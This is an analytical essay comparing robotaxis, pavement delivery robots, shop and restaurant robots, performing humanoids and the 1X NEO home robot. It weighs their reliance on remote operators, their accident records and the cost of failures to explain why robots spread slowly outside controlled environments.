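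California's regulator publishes how often remote staff help stopped cars. In the third quarter of 2026, they helped Waymo's cars 161,824 times, according to *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026). That is about four times per 100 rides, or once every 206 miles. If Bloomberg's fleet estimates are about right, each car needed help a little less than once a day on average. The rate per mile was the same as in the previous quarter, so Waymo's need for remote staff is growing about as fast as its mileage.

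A remote team works well as long as the cars get stuck at different times. On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco put out traffic lights across much of the city. Waymo's software can treat a dead signal as a four-way stop, but some cars first sent remote staff a request for confirmation, and the requests came in faster than staff could answer them. Cars stood at junctions and blocked traffic, and Waymo suspended the service.

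### Rides, crashes and the comparison with human drivers

Waymo completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September 2026, about 51,000 a day and 50% more than a year earlier. Rides in the third quarter were 3% below the second, because July and August were weak. The cars had no passenger aboard for 47.9% of their miles.

In the same quarter Waymo reported 201 collisions in California over 33.3 million miles, or 6.0 per million, down from 291 over a shorter distance. Hubbard calls the fall impressive. But the regulator counts any contact, however minor, and people rarely report a scraped bumper, so there is no comparable figure for human drivers.

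Kusano and colleagues, who work for Waymo, tried to compare its cars fairly with human drivers in a 2025 paper covering 56.7 million driverless miles. They counted only crashes with outcomes that usually leave a record, such as an injury or an opened airbag. They calculated the human crash rate by dividing the crashes in police records by the miles people drove in the same counties. They left out freeways, gave more weight to the parts of each city where Waymo drives most, and raised the human injury figure to allow for unreported crashes. Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries than this benchmark, 92% fewer that injured a pedestrian, and 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections.

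Only large mistakes in the method could remove differences this large. There are still fair objections. Waymo's own researchers did the analysis, although much of the crash data is public. The correction for unreported crashes is an estimate. The benchmark includes drunk drivers and old cars without modern brakes, so Waymo's advantage over a sober person in a new car would be smaller. The figure for serious injuries is based on a handful of Waymo crashes.

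Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, has long argued that robotaxis have not driven far enough to show that they kill fewer people than human drivers do. In 2016 the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, calculated that showing this would take 275 million miles without a death. Americans then died in crashes at a rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. At that rate, one would expect three deaths in 275 million miles, and the chance of none would be only about 5% (e⁻³). A single death would increase the distance needed. At its recent pace, Waymo drives 275 million miles in California in about two years, so Koopman's objection is becoming weaker.

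A single crash badly set back Cruise, a former rival of Waymo. In San Francisco in October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which hit her and stopped. The robotaxi then pulled over towards the kerb, which is normally the safe thing for a car in trouble to do, and dragged her about six metres. California suspended the company's permits that month, and its owner, General Motors, stopped funding the robotaxis in December 2024.

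### Is a mapped service area a controlled environment?

Waymo decides which streets its cars use and in what conditions. These limits are called the operational design domain. In 2026 Waymo narrowed this domain by taking its cars off freeways for more than two months, then brought them back gradually from the end of July.

A map makes a city street more predictable for a robot, but it doesn't control who is there or limit the harm a mistake can do. Cyclists aren't trained to share the road with robots, no fence keeps children away, and a crash can kill. A mapped city is best described as semi-structured.

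Waymo opened driverless rides to the general public in part of the Phoenix area in 2020. In October 2026 it was adding nearly 250 square miles across five areas within a week (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*). That is about a sixth of the combined area Bloomberg had given for 12 cities a few weeks earlier. This pace suggests that the cars can work without engineers preparing every street at length.

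The week slightly understates the time involved, because preparation came before it. Waymo's California miles with no ride assigned rose 50% in the third quarter, and Hubbard thinks that driving in future territory may be part of the reason. Waymo also needed permission to expand, which the state gave in mid-August. The area Waymo reports on then grew from five counties to 18, well before the rides expanded. Even so, the speed suggests that most of what the software needs carries over from one American city to another, as Melonee Wise expected it to between hotels and between warehouses. Her expectation that driverless cars would take much longer than robots in hotels and hospitals now looks less accurate.

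### Delivery robots leave the campus

Pavement delivery robots are low, wheeled boxes with a locked compartment that the customer opens with a phone. The best-known operators are Starship, which began in Estonia, and the American companies Serve and Coco. The robot typically follows a route on a stored map at about walking pace and uses cameras and other sensors to avoid people and obstacles. When it gets stuck, a person takes over remotely.

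Roads are the hardest part of the trip. A robot 70 centimetres long needs about five seconds to cross a seven-metre street at 1.5 m/s, and a car doing 30 mph covers 69 metres in that time. To leave a two-second margin, the robot has to detect cars nearly 100 metres away, often from behind a parked van that its cameras can't see over. At traffic lights, it has to read the signal instead.

Fleet sizes are easier to find than delivery counts:

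- Starship said in October 2025 that about 2,700 robots had made more than 9 million deliveries since it started.
- Coco gave a total of more than 500,000 deliveries in mid-2025.
- Serve Robotics (2026) says it has deployed more than 2,000 robots, but an average of only 792 a day were making deliveries in the second quarter of 2026, including indoor robots in hospitals. It gives no delivery count.

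Serve's fleet earned $2.3 million in that quarter, or about $32 per active robot per day, and nearly half of its food delivery revenue came from advertising. Each robot therefore probably makes only a few deliveries a day, compared with about two dozen rides for a Waymo car in California.

Starship's delivery robots began in places that suited them. The company chose Milton Keynes, an English new town with a network of paths separate from the main roads, in 2018, and George Mason University in Virginia in January 2019. A campus has wide paths, few cars, many potential customers close together and a single owner who can give permission. *Making Sense of Public Space for Robot Design*, a study by Pelikan, Mutlu and Reeves of Starship robots and driverless shuttle buses in several countries, describes how campus paths are nearly empty during classes and crowded between them, so an operator can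 plan around the rush.

In June 2026 Starship Technologies left the more than 60 college campuses where its robots had been working. King (2026), in *Delivery Robots Abandon College Campuses Like A Failed Military Occupation*, reports that its 1,200 robots there were to move to cities. Starship Technologies (2026) described the change as a shift to supermarket chains and hot food. Under the usual explanation, the robots should have moved the other way, since a campus is easier for a robot than a city. Serve Robotics told investors in March 2026 that it had grown from a single city to a fleet in several during 2025. By August it had cut its 2026 revenue forecast from about $26 million to between $9 million and $10 million, because fewer Uber Eats orders were coming through than expected. That month Uber sold its whole stake in the company, citing "different goals" (The American Bazaar, *Uber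 sells entire stake in Serve Robotics, citing ‘different goals’*, 2026).

### What went wrong on pavements

Width is the most basic problem. A Starship robot is about 55 centimetres wide and a wheelchair user needs about 90, so they can pass each other only where about a metre and a half of pavement is clear. In October 2019 Emily Ackerman, a wheelchair user at the University of Pittsburgh, reported that a Starship robot had left her stuck in a busy road by stopping on the dropped kerb while she was crossing. The university paused its trial of the robots.

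Some cities restricted pavement robots before much had gone wrong. In December 2017 San Francisco limited them to three per company and nine in total, allowed them only in industrial districts, and required a person to stay close by. These rules in effect confined the robots to a more controlled environment. In December 2021, after disability advocates raised concerns, Toronto banned them from pavements and cycle lanes, pending a provincial trial scheme.

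Chicago allowed delivery robots and has had several embarrassing failures. Early in 2026 a Coco robot and a Serve robot crashed into bus shelters within days of each other. At the start of September several Coco robots blocked a pavement, as ABC7 Chicago's *Delivery robots clog Chicago sidewalk* (2026) reports. Coco said that a deployment error had made them all reroute at once as they left their station, and that it had cleared them within minutes and added safeguards. A video of the blockage spread, and residents complained about pavement traffic jams, according to CBS News' *Video of Coco delivery robot swarm in Lincoln Park goes viral* (2026). Human couriers also block pavements, but they don't all do so at once because of a single error.

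The most serious recent case was in Tallinn, Starship's home city. At about 6 pm on 26 October 2026, a Starship robot making a delivery for Bolt entered a pedestrian crossing on a red light. A city bus braked sharply but still hit it, and standing passengers fell. The transport company said that up to nine people were hurt, according to The Machine Record's *A Starship Technologies delivery robot entered a pedestrian crossing*. The company also alleged that the robot had left before the police arrived, but Starship said its data showed the robot waiting beside the road for several minutes.

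Starship blamed the error on night-time lighting, an illuminated advertisement and how the pedestrian and vehicle signals lined up. A factory engineer would avoid all three with fixed lamps and a camera pointed at one thing. Starship routed its robots away from the junction while it investigated. The case also shows a limit of judging a robot by its kinetic energy, because this one had far too little to hurt nine people directly but made a bus driver brake.

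Starship stopped its deliveries in Sheffield after five months because of vandalism, amid residents' worries about the robots' cameras and about jobs, according to the technology site Gagadget. The dispute continues elsewhere in Britain. Living Streets, a pedestrian charity, called for an outright ban in October 2026, according to Business Matters' *Living Streets calls for ban on delivery robots as trials spread* (2026). It listed seven towns and cities with robots, including Leeds, Bristol and Milton Keynes, and said that no laws governed their use. It also cited a YouGov poll in which 60% said the robots should not be on pavements, but gave no sample size or dates.

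The government says the robots already work in partnership with local councils. It plans to allow formal trials under a new bill, with local leaders deciding whether to take part, and has promised a public consultation before any permanent rules. The food delivery company Deliveroo is starting with Coco robots in Canary Wharf, a privately managed business district in east London, and then in four other places where councils allow them. Its chief executive, Miki Kuusi, says that fears fade once people see the robots at work, because "they blend in". That may be true of Canary Wharf, one of the most orderly parts of London, but experience there is a weaker guide to narrow streets where bins are left out for collection.

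American cities are considering whether fees and data from delivery robots could help pay for better pavements, according to Next City's *Could delivery robots help pay for better city sidewalks?* (2026). Smoother, wider pavements would help wheelchair users as well as robots, so this is one of the few changes that both sides of the dispute might want.

### The people who make room

These robots rely heavily on unpaid work by people nearby. Pelikan and colleagues saw bins and rubbish bags block delivery robots, and an abandoned shopping trolley roll slowly into one. High kerbs and steep roads stopped some robots. Uneven surfaces slowed others or made them brake hard, including surfaces made uneven on purpose to help people find their way. Blowing leaves could register as obstacles. Two people chatting in the middle of the path can also be hard for a robot to get past, whereas a pedestrian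 can say "excuse me".

Dobrosovestnova spent several years studying how people in Tallinn live with Starship's robots. *Inconsequential Encounters* (2025) describes reactions ranging from changing course slightly to stopping to help, and Dobrosovestnova's earlier work looked at robots stuck in snow. People variously saw helping as an act of care, as work for a company, or as a sign that the robots depended on people when they shouldn't. Many took some pride in the robots, perhaps because Starship has Estonian roots. People in Sheffield had no such reason to like them, so the Tallinn results may not apply elsewhere.

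This matters for the usual explanation because strangers who help the robot are doing a factory technician's job. When a stranger lifts it out of the snow, the company's autonomy figures may never include this help. When strangers are hostile, as some were in Sheffield, the robot loses this help and faces a new hazard.

### Why have cars gone further than delivery robots?

Robotaxis now do far more work than delivery robots, and across whole cities, even though they could do far more harm in a crash. A two-tonne robotaxi at 30 mph has about 200,000 joules of kinetic energy, roughly 5,000 times as much as a delivery robot at walking pace. Delivery robots also started early. Starship was delivering groceries in Milton Keynes before the public could ride in a Waymo with an empty driver's seat.

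The best explanation is that roads are more structured than pavements, even though the machines on them are more dangerous.

| What the software has to work out | On a road | On a pavement |
|---|---|---|
| Where others will go | Mostly along lanes, in one direction | Anywhere, at any moment |
| Who goes first | Signals, signs and priority rules | A glance or a step aside |
| What is in the way | Mostly vehicles, which move off or get a ticket | Bins, scaffolding, café chairs, parked bikes |
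| Whether there is room | Usually, because engineers sized the lane for cars | Often not, if someone is coming the other way |

A car's software can use traffic law to help predict what drivers will do. Most drivers stop at a red light, and those who don't are breaking a known rule. On a pavement there is often no such rule. McClure (2026) complains in *The biggest issues with delivery robots are exactly what you'd think* that delivery robots too often fail to understand the rules of the road or the pavement, but the pavement's rules are mostly unwritten manners.

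Lanes and signals alone don't make roads easy for robots. The shuttle buses that Pelikan and colleagues studied struggled on roads even at low speed with a safety driver aboard. They followed a fixed path and couldn't steer around a parked bicycle, so the safety driver had to get out and move it. Roadside grass set off emergency stops until the drivers began carrying clippers. Near one school, the buses kept blocking parents who were dropping off children, so the operator moved the start of service to after the morning rush. Waymo's cars drive on similar streets with no one aboard. Lanes and signals help only a machine with good enough sensors and software to use them, and a car can carry more of both than a small pavement robot.

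Robotaxis and pavement robots also need permission from different authorities. California licenses robotaxis at state level, so San Francisco could object to Waymo but not keep it out. The city itself decides what may use its pavements, and in 2017 it allowed nine robots on them. By September 2026 the San Francisco area had more than 1,200 Waymo cars.

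## What has happened to robots in shops, restaurants and homes?

A robot in a shop avoids two problems it would face on a pavement, because one owner decides whether it may be there and the floor is level, dry and well lit. A supermarket is still much harder for a robot than a warehouse holding the same goods.

Warehouse staff scan a box each time they move it, so the computer has a record of where everything is, but shop customers scan nothing until they pay. When a customer leaves a jar of olives among the breakfast cereals, the computer still lists it under olives. If a shop displays 30,000 items and customers leave 1% of them in the wrong place, a robot that fetches goods has the wrong location for 300 items. Shop staff also pack shelves tightly to attract shoppers, which leaves little room for a robot's gripper.

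People cause even more trouble for a shop robot than the stock does. A warehouse manager can make an aisle one-way or close it, but a shop manager who did that would lose sales. Customers leave trolleys across the aisle while they read labels, and children run out from behind displays. Shoppers aren't trained to make way for a robot, and a robot that stops whenever somebody comes close will end up blocking the aisle.

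Most robots in shops therefore touch very little apart from the floor.

### Scanning shelves

In 2018 Walmart was testing robots from the start-up Bossa Nova in 50 of its US stores. According to Fortune (2018), the robots looked like vacuum cleaners with small towers attached, and they drove along the aisles checking whether the shelves had enough toilet paper and whether the detergent had the right price tag. They needed only cameras for this and didn't have to handle the goods.

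In January 2020 Walmart planned to add shelf-scanning robots to another 650 stores by the end of the summer, for a total of 1,000. Officials said the robots could do the job up to twice a day, when it had taken as long as two weeks before, according to Retail TouchPoints' *WSJ*. That November Walmart ended its contract for the robots. Chain Store Age's *Walmart decides against using robots for shelf scanning* reports that the chain had about 500 of them and more than 4,700 stores.

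*Walmart Unplugs Its Fleet of Shelf-Scanning Robots* (Das, 2020) summarises three reasons The Wall Street Journal reported for the decision. Walmart had found other, often simpler, methods that worked just as well. Growth in online orders had put more workers in the aisles, and they could spot empty shelves as they picked the goods. The head of Walmart's US business had also mentioned that customers might react badly to a six-foot (1.8-metre) robot in the aisle.

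None of these reasons is a technical failure. Bossa Nova's chief executive, Sarjoun Skaff, said that the robots had "excelled in more than 500 of the world's most challenging stores", according to Fierce Electronics' *Walmart fires store robots, but Bossa Nova remains bullish*. Skaff was defending his product, but Walmart told Retail Dive only that it was "trying other ideas". A writer in The Robot Report accepted that people might do the checks as well as robots during the pandemic, when online orders rose sharply, but considered that period unusual.

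Other chains kept using scanning robots. Target was testing one from Simbe Robotics in 2018. The supermarket chain Schnucks announced in 2021 that it would put Simbe's robot in all its stores, and the warehouse club BJ's did the same in 2023. Walmart's sister chain, Sam's Club, found a cheaper arrangement in 2022, when it fitted scanning towers to the floor-scrubbing robots in nearly 600 clubs, since those robots already had to drive down every aisle.

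### Cleaning floors and carrying trays

Walmart also kept its floor scrubbers when it dropped Bossa Nova. Professional cleaning robots mainly clean floors. IFR ranks them third by sales in 2025 among professional service robots, after transport and hospitality robots.

A typical robot floor scrubber learns its route much as a welding arm does. An employee drives it round the shop once, and it records the path and repeats it, steering around obstacles or stopping for them. It can also work when the shop is closed or nearly empty, so that it meets few or no customers. If it misses a patch, it can clean it the next day, as a household robot vacuum can.

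Restaurant robots work among customers, but people load and unload them. Kitchen staff put plates on the robot's shelves and enter a table number, and the robot drives there and waits while the diners take their food. By the end of 2022 the Japanese restaurant group Skylark had about 3,000 of these robots in about 2,100 restaurants, more than four times as many sites as Bossa Nova had at Walmart. A robot carrying hot soup could scald a toddler, but the tables rarely move and most customers are sitting down.

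Robot coffee kiosks in shopping centres use an arm much like a factory's to handle cups and machines. The arm sits behind glass, so the kiosk is in effect a small work cell with the customer outside it.

### Patrolling

The record of security robots is less clear. The best-known is the K5 from the American company Knightscope, a wheeled cone about 1.5 metres tall that weighs at least 136 kilograms. *Would I Feel More Secure With a Robot?* (Marcu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) lists its main functions as filming in all directions, detecting people and unusual heat, and connecting passers-by to a guard through an intercom. Knightscope's customers use its robots in car parks, airports, hospitals, hotels and commercial buildings.

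In July 2016 a Knightscope K5 robot knocked over a 16-month-old boy and ran over his foot while patrolling the Stanford Shopping Center in California. His mother said the robot did not stop. Knightscope said that the robot had steered to avoid him, that he had run backwards into it, and that its motors had not registered an obstacle. The boy had a scrape and a swollen foot. Knightscope apologised and took its robots there out of service while it investigated.

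The K5's low speed and low centre of gravity gave little protection in this case, because the danger came from its weight. If four wheels share its 136 kilograms equally, each presses down with about 330 newtons. A bumper or motor sensor tuned to walls and adults may not detect a toddler's foot.

Patrol robots can also fail without hurting anyone. New York's police tried a K5 in the Times Square subway station from September 2023 and withdrew it about five months later. The robot could not use stairs, and officers had to accompany it. Marcu and colleagues also mention reports that women passengers and security staff at LaGuardia airport found Knightscope's robots creepy. The city's police had earlier cancelled a contract for Digidog, a four-legged robot from Boston Dynamics, after a public backlash over surveillance.

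Marcu and colleagues interviewed 17 Americans in 2020 and showed them pictures of a K5 in places such as an airport, a shopping centre and a playground. Participants would accept some surveillance in exchange for less crime where the risk was high, but not facial recognition. They were unsure how autonomous the robot was. The sample was small and included no Black participants, an important gap in a study about policing.

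### Handling goods in Japan and China

The few robots that pick things up in shops mostly work where customers can't go. The Japanese company Telexistence makes an arm that restocks drinks from behind the refrigerator. It runs on a rail in a narrow storage space and handles only bottles and cans. By late 2025 these arms were working in about 300 convenience stores in Tokyo.

Workers in Manila each watch about 50 of the arms and use a virtual-reality headset to take control when something goes wrong, such as a dropped bottle. They reportedly have to do this about 4% of the time. If all 50 arms were running at once, an average of two would need help at any moment, more than one person can manage. So the arms must be idle for much of the day, or the 4% must measure something other than time.

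In 2025, wheeled humanoid robots from the Chinese start-up Galbot were fetching medicines in about ten Beijing pharmacies, and the company planned to reach 100 shops. Galbot says the robots work without teleoperation. Their job is easier than it looks because medicines come in small, regular boxes and stay behind the counter, where customers don't rearrange them.

Shipments of humanoids for public places are rising fast. According to the news site HumanoidMegaHub, the research firm Counterpoint counted more than 16,000 humanoids shipped in the third quarter of 2026 and over 38,000 in the year to that point. Theme parks, shops and other public venues accounted for most of the growth. The same site reports that the property company Mitsubishi Estate has started using humanoids from the Chinese maker AgiBot at its Tokyo headquarters.

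Shipments are a poor guide to how many humanoids do useful work, though. Nexithon Technologies' *The Humanoid Deployment Ledger* (2026) cites an estimate by Alex Zhou, founder of the robot-hand maker LinkerBot, that about 20,000 humanoids were installed worldwide in 2025 but only a few thousand were working. Zhou says most of the others were bought for entertainment. IFR's figure for 2025 is lower, at 7,000, at least partly because it excludes robots under 140 centimetres, which include some of the most popular robots used in performances. IFR adds that most current humanoids have specialised uses and often need a person to control them remotely.

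### Accidents at shows

Entertainment seems an undemanding job for a robot, since a wrong dance step does no harm. But it puts an actively balanced machine with fast-moving limbs in front of a crowd. Besides the dancing robot that fell on a mother in a Hunan shopping centre, there have been several accidents and frights:

| Where | What the robot was doing | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Festival in northern China, February 2025 | A full-size humanoid from the Chinese maker Unitree stood near a crowd behind a barrier | It lurched towards the spectators, and security staff pulled it back |
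| Robot sports event in China | Running on a track | It left the track and hit a spectator |
| Festival in Shanxi province, March 2026 | A Unitree G1, a humanoid about 1.3 metres tall, was dancing | Its swinging arm injured a child |
| Amusement park in Xinjiang, reported in June 2026 | Another G1 was performing martial arts | Its foot hit a kindergarten boy in the stomach during a spinning kick |

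The last three come from Lim (2026), *The Moment a Child Approached, a Kick to the Stomach*, in The Asia Business Daily. The boy in Xinjiang crouched in pain but reportedly had no serious injury. A video of the kick spread widely (Zwiezen, 2026, *Robot Kicks Small Child In Stomach During Event*). Engineers said the robot was working "as intended" (Prada, 2026, *Humanoid Robot Kicks Small Child in the Stomach During Public Demonstration*).

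The engineers were probably right. A performing humanoid adjusts its balance as it moves, but otherwise it plays back a stored routine, much as a welding arm does. Lim writes that such robots are still poor at noticing and avoiding sudden changes around them. A factory would put a fence around such a machine, but at the amusement park a small boy could lean in close enough for the foot to reach him. The G1's size may have made this more likely, since a robot no taller than a schoolchild looks less dangerous than a full-size one.

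Lim puts the force of the G1's kick at about 100 newtons, which is the weight of a 10-kilogram object and seems too low for a spinning kick. If the moving foot and lower leg have an effective mass of 2 kilograms and travel at 3 m/s, the spring model that engineers use for robot arms gives a force of roughly 400 newtons on an adult's abdomen. The model's limits come from tests on adults, so they can't establish that a kick is safe for a child.

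Falls can also damage a robot in ways that put bystanders at risk. In August 2026 a Chinese robot training for a competition ran into a wall, fell on its back and threw out a shower of sparks, according to Landymore's *This Has to Be the Most Amazing Robot Death We’ve Ever Seen* (2026).

### The first humanoids for sale to households

Households want a robot that can do whatever needs doing, unlike a show robot, which repeats one routine. The first serious attempt to sell a humanoid for general housework is NEO, from the Norwegian-founded company 1X. It went on pre-order in October 2025 for $20,000, or $499 a month with a six-month minimum.

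1X's home robot NEO weighs 30 kilograms and can carry 25, according to the company's announcement, *NEO Home Robot* (Jang, Sleeper and Børnich, 2025). Motors pull on tendons to move its joints, which makes its movements gentler, and soft polymer and a knitted suit cover its body. At that weight and a height of about 168 centimetres, it falls with less than half the energy of a typical 70-kilogram humanoid, but it still needs power to stay upright.

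1X promised that its NEO robot would open doors for guests, fetch items and turn off the lights from the first day. For a chore NEO doesn't know, the owner can book a 1X "Expert", a remote operator who guides the robot through the job. Notebookcheck points out that 1X had not specified which functions would be fully autonomous at launch. This makes it hard for a buyer to know how much the $20,000 robot can do without a remote operator.

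### What the remote operator does

The owner chooses a task and a time in an app. At that time the operator puts on a virtual-reality headset, sees through NEO's cameras and controls its arms and hands. The operator does what the robot cannot, such as recognising a half-hidden sock or guessing which cupboard the cups belong in. 1X records the session as training data.

Bernt Børnich, 1X's chief executive, has been open about this exchange. "If we don't have your data, we can't make the product better," he told The Wall Street Journal, as DroneXL (2025) reports. Daring Fireball's *Joanna Stern on the 1X Neo* (2025) called the product "nothing but a scam" and predicted that it would never become usefully autonomous. That seems too harsh on the method, because recordings from many different homes were the data that most helped Physical Intelligence's model in unfamiliar places, and customers'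 homes are a good source of them. But this doesn't show that 1X will collect enough data, or that customers should pay to provide it.

An operator's time also limits how much help 1X can offer. At $20 an hour, the $499 monthly fee would buy about 25 hours, or 50 minutes a day, and leave nothing to pay for the robot. One worker in Manila can watch 50 robot arms that stock drinks because each arm rarely needs help. If NEO needs an operator for a whole chore, each operator can serve only one home at a time.

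### Strangers in the living room

A company employee who helps a robot remotely can see inside the home. According to *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры* (2026), in the Russian technology magazine Компьютерра, NEO's operator connects only with the owner's permission and at the agreed time. The system can blur people in the picture, the owner can make rooms off limits, and a ring on the robot's head lights up during a session. 1X also lets owners opt out of helping to improve the robot, according to TechRadar's *Neo robot sounds like the answer to our home chore prayers*.

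These measures reduce some of the risk. Blurring can hide a face, but an operator tidying a desk has to see the letters and medicine packets on it. The owner also has to trust that 1X's software enforces the limits. TechRadar describes people's fear that somebody could use the robot to ransack a home, which a hacked camera could not do. One Reddit user imagined police with a warrant ordering an operator to search the drawers while the owner was out, then conceded that this would not be legal.

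### How well does NEO work?

The most detailed independent account of NEO is still Joanna Stern's October 2025 test for the Wall Street Journal. NEO did none of the chores autonomously, according to Fortune (2025). With an operator controlling it, the robot took more than a minute to fetch a bottle of water from the refrigerator, five minutes to load three glasses and some dishes into a dishwasher, and two minutes to fold a shirt. It nearly fell over while closing the dishwasher.

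The robot was slow even with a person making the decisions, which only partly fits Russ Tedrake's view that robots mainly need better control, not better hardware. The operator could do every chore, which a robot on its own probably could not, but the body and the controls were still slow and unsteady. Better AI alone would not have kept the robot upright at the dishwasher door.

Компьютерра also reports that when the hosts of a New York Times podcast tested NEO, it could not pick an object up from the floor, lost its balance and again needed a person to finish the tasks. This account is second-hand, so it is weaker evidence than Stern's.

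In *Teleop, not autonomy, is the path for 1X’s NEO humanoid*, Crowe praised NEO's design and teleoperation but saw a major gap between what the robot could do and the autonomy promised for 2026. By July 2026, 1X had given NEO new hands with touch sensing and force control, but Vargas (2026), in *Home robots can already walk*, still thought it needed reliable autonomy before it could do everyday chores.

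1X has begun full production of its humanoid household robot, NEO, at a factory in Hayward, California, and planned the first deliveries to private customers by the end of 2026, according to heise online's *1X to deliver humanoid household robot Neo to US customers in 2026*. Contrary Research's investment research page *1X* says the first consumer deployments have started. No independent account of a customer living with NEO for weeks seems to be available yet, and only such an account would show how often the robot needs human help.

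Other makers are further from home use. Tesla has delayed customer deliveries of its Optimus humanoid to late 2027 because of problems with its hands, durability and AI (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem*). Figure has tested its robots in rented homes, where they finished just over half of their tasks. Sunday Robotics put its household robot on a wheeled base instead of legs and planned a trial with 50 families for late 2026.

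Makers' videos don't establish how independently these robots work. Token Runner's *Who's Holding the Controller?* (2026) looked at ten videos from six manufacturers. Three, all from Figure, stated that the robot was autonomous, one was partly labelled, five gave no indication, and the site could not check the last. In Koetsier (2026), *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder*, Erikk Cass of iMerit, which sells AI training data, says he thinks humanoid makers are about a decade behind driverless-car companies in building systems that learn from every failure. iMerit would profit from building such systems, but the gap is plausible because Waymo has well over 100 million driverless miles to learn from and no humanoid maker has a comparable record from homes.

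### What the lasting robots have in common

The robots that have stayed in shops and restaurants are slow, stand on a stable wheeled base and do one job. Shelf scanners touch nothing, scrubbers touch only the floor, and tray carriers let kitchen staff and diners lift the plates. Telexistence's arm grips things, but it handles only drinks containers, in a space that customers can't enter.

NEO is slow and unusually light, but it balances on two legs and its owners will expect it to handle nearly everything in the house. Humanoids that perform in shows do only one job, but their limbs move fast and close to a crowd. Weight can make a robot dangerous even when it is slow, stable and has no need to touch anyone, as when the K5 ran over a child's foot.

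Walmart dropped Bossa Nova's robot even though, like the robots that last, it was slow and stable and didn't handle goods. Those features can make a robot acceptable in a shop, but the shop won't keep it if a worker already in the aisle can spot the empty shelf.

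## Is control of the environment the real reason, or is it cost?

Bossa Nova's robots could check shelves in Walmart's aisles, but Walmart dropped them because it had found simpler ways to do the job. Cases like this suggest that cost, rather than control of the environment, may decide where companies use robots, and that factories happen to be where robots save the most money. The two explanations overlap, because a fence or a fixture saves money by preventing mistakes. They lead to different predictions for orderly places with too little work for a robot, and for wild places where a human worker would be very expensive.

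### The price of a failure

Suppose a robot replaces labour worth $20 an hour and costs $8 an hour to run, including its purchase price, power and maintenance. That leaves $12 an hour to cover the cost of failures. The robot breaks even at (V − C)/F failures an hour, where V is the hourly value of the labour, C is the hourly running cost and F is the cost of one failure. If a failure only means that a technician has to clear a jam, at a cost of $10, the robot breaks even at 1.2 failures an hour. If a failure among the public costs $200, it breaks even at one failure in about 17 hours.

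| What a failure means (invented prices) | Price | Break-even rate |
|---|---|---|
| A technician clears a jam | $10 | One every 50 minutes |
| A refund, an apology and a rescue by van | $200 | One every 17 hours |
| A wrecked shop display | $5,000 | One every 10 working weeks |
| A serious injury | $2 million | One every 83 working years |

If the same robot fails once every five hours in both places, failures cost $2 an hour in the warehouse and $40 an hour among the public. After those costs, it still saves $10 an hour in the warehouse but loses $28 an hour among the public. In practice, it would also fail more often on the street. If it failed three times as often there, and each failure cost 20 times as much, its hourly failure costs would be 60 times as high.

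Even if cost is the only reason robots work in controlled environments first, the environment still matters, because control reduces both the number of failures and the cost of each one. A fence is worth buying if these savings exceed its cost.

However, a fleet that worked a million hours a year at the break-even rate for serious injuries would badly hurt about six people a year and still cover its costs. Regulators would step in even if the fleet was breaking even. California suspended Cruise's permits after a single crash.

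*CostNav* (Kim, Seong and colleagues, 2025) used researched prices instead of invented ones. The researchers simulated a Segway delivery robot on a network of city pavements and tested seven navigation programs on 100 attempted popcorn deliveries each. Each successful delivery earned $3.49. They also counted the costs of refunds, repairs, damaged property and injured pedestrians, based on company filings, price lists and crash statistics.

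All seven programs lost money. The most successful delivered 70% of its orders, and on average it earned $2.44 and cost $30.85 per run. Pedestrian injuries made up nearly half of that cost, and electricity made up two hundredths of a cent. The injury costs are uncertain because the researchers scaled them down from car crashes according to weight, but every program still lost money when they set those costs to zero. In eight trials with a real robot, the best program hurt nobody, succeeded five times and lost $19.65 per run.

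If all the simulated costs came from the failed runs, each failure cost about $103. The robot would then have to succeed about 97% of the time to cover the cost of its failures, before recovering its own purchase price. Commercial delivery robots presumably succeed much more than 70% of the time, since Starship has made 9 million deliveries.

In Asplund's interview *Zach Rash & Daniel Singer, CEO & CBO of Coco Robotics*, Singer gives a similar example for the delivery-robot company. Suppose it makes $1 on each order and has to refund $50 when one goes wrong. On 100 orders, it makes about $100 if all arrive, about $50 if one fails, and roughly nothing if two fail. Singer stresses that these aren't Coco's real numbers, but the example shows why completing 99% of orders instead of 98% can matter more to a delivery company than a cheaper robot.

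### Who buys the hours

A factory can buy thousands of hours of the same work from a robot and measure the savings. The best public figures on whether a humanoid saves money come from Agility Robotics, which had to publish its cost assumptions when it prepared to list its shares. According to *Agility Robotics reports $1.8M revenue ahead of humanoid SPAC* (Crowe, 2026), a customer can lease the next version of Digit, the company's humanoid, for about $8,500 a month plus $25,000 for setup, or buy one for about $200,000 plus $20,000 for deployment and $36,000 a year for software and maintenance.

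Agility compares Digit with a worker who costs $30.50 an hour including benefits. The table spreads the lease and setup fee over a five-year life. The last column uses an estimate from the bank JPMorgan that it currently takes about two humanoids to match one person, as cited in *Does a robot cost $2 or $35 an hour?* (Minevich, 2026).

| Hours worked a week | Cost per robot-hour | Cost if two robots replace one worker |
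|---|---|---|
| 40 (one shift) | $51 | $103 |
| 68 | $30 | $61 |
| 120 (two 10-hour shifts, six days) | $17 | $34 |

A factory that runs one shift would lose money on Digit no matter how tidy its floor was. If JPMorgan is right, a warehouse that ran it 120 hours a week would lose money too. Some estimates of the hourly cost are much lower, including $2 from the consultancy Roland Berger, but Minevich explains that this figure leaves out the price of the robot.

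Agility also told investors that a buyer could recover the initial outlay in about 1.1 years. 虎嗅, a Chinese business site, points out in *人形机器人公布价格与工时，但经济账尚未落定* (2026) that this assumes a 120-hour week and omits deployment and maintenance. Including those costs raises the payback time to about 1.4 years. On a single shift of 40 hours a week, payback would take about eight years at today's wages, longer than the five years Agility expects the robot to last.

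The plan depends on each robot working 31,000 hours. So far, all of Agility's robots together have worked about 65,000 hours at customers' sites, roughly the planned lifetime of two robots. Rojas (2026) notes in *A warehouse robot's sticker price promises $2 an hour of labor* that the company hasn't published how many totes Digit moves in an hour, so nobody outside the company can check whether Digit does as much work in an hour as a person.

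Agility had $1.8 million in sales in 2025 and an operating loss of $140 million, and 智东西 reports that the cost of those sales was 2.5 times the revenue. Its $300 million order for the next Digit comes from a related party, which will receive rights to buy Agility shares if it orders at least 1,000 robots. That makes the order weaker evidence of demand than an ordinary sale.

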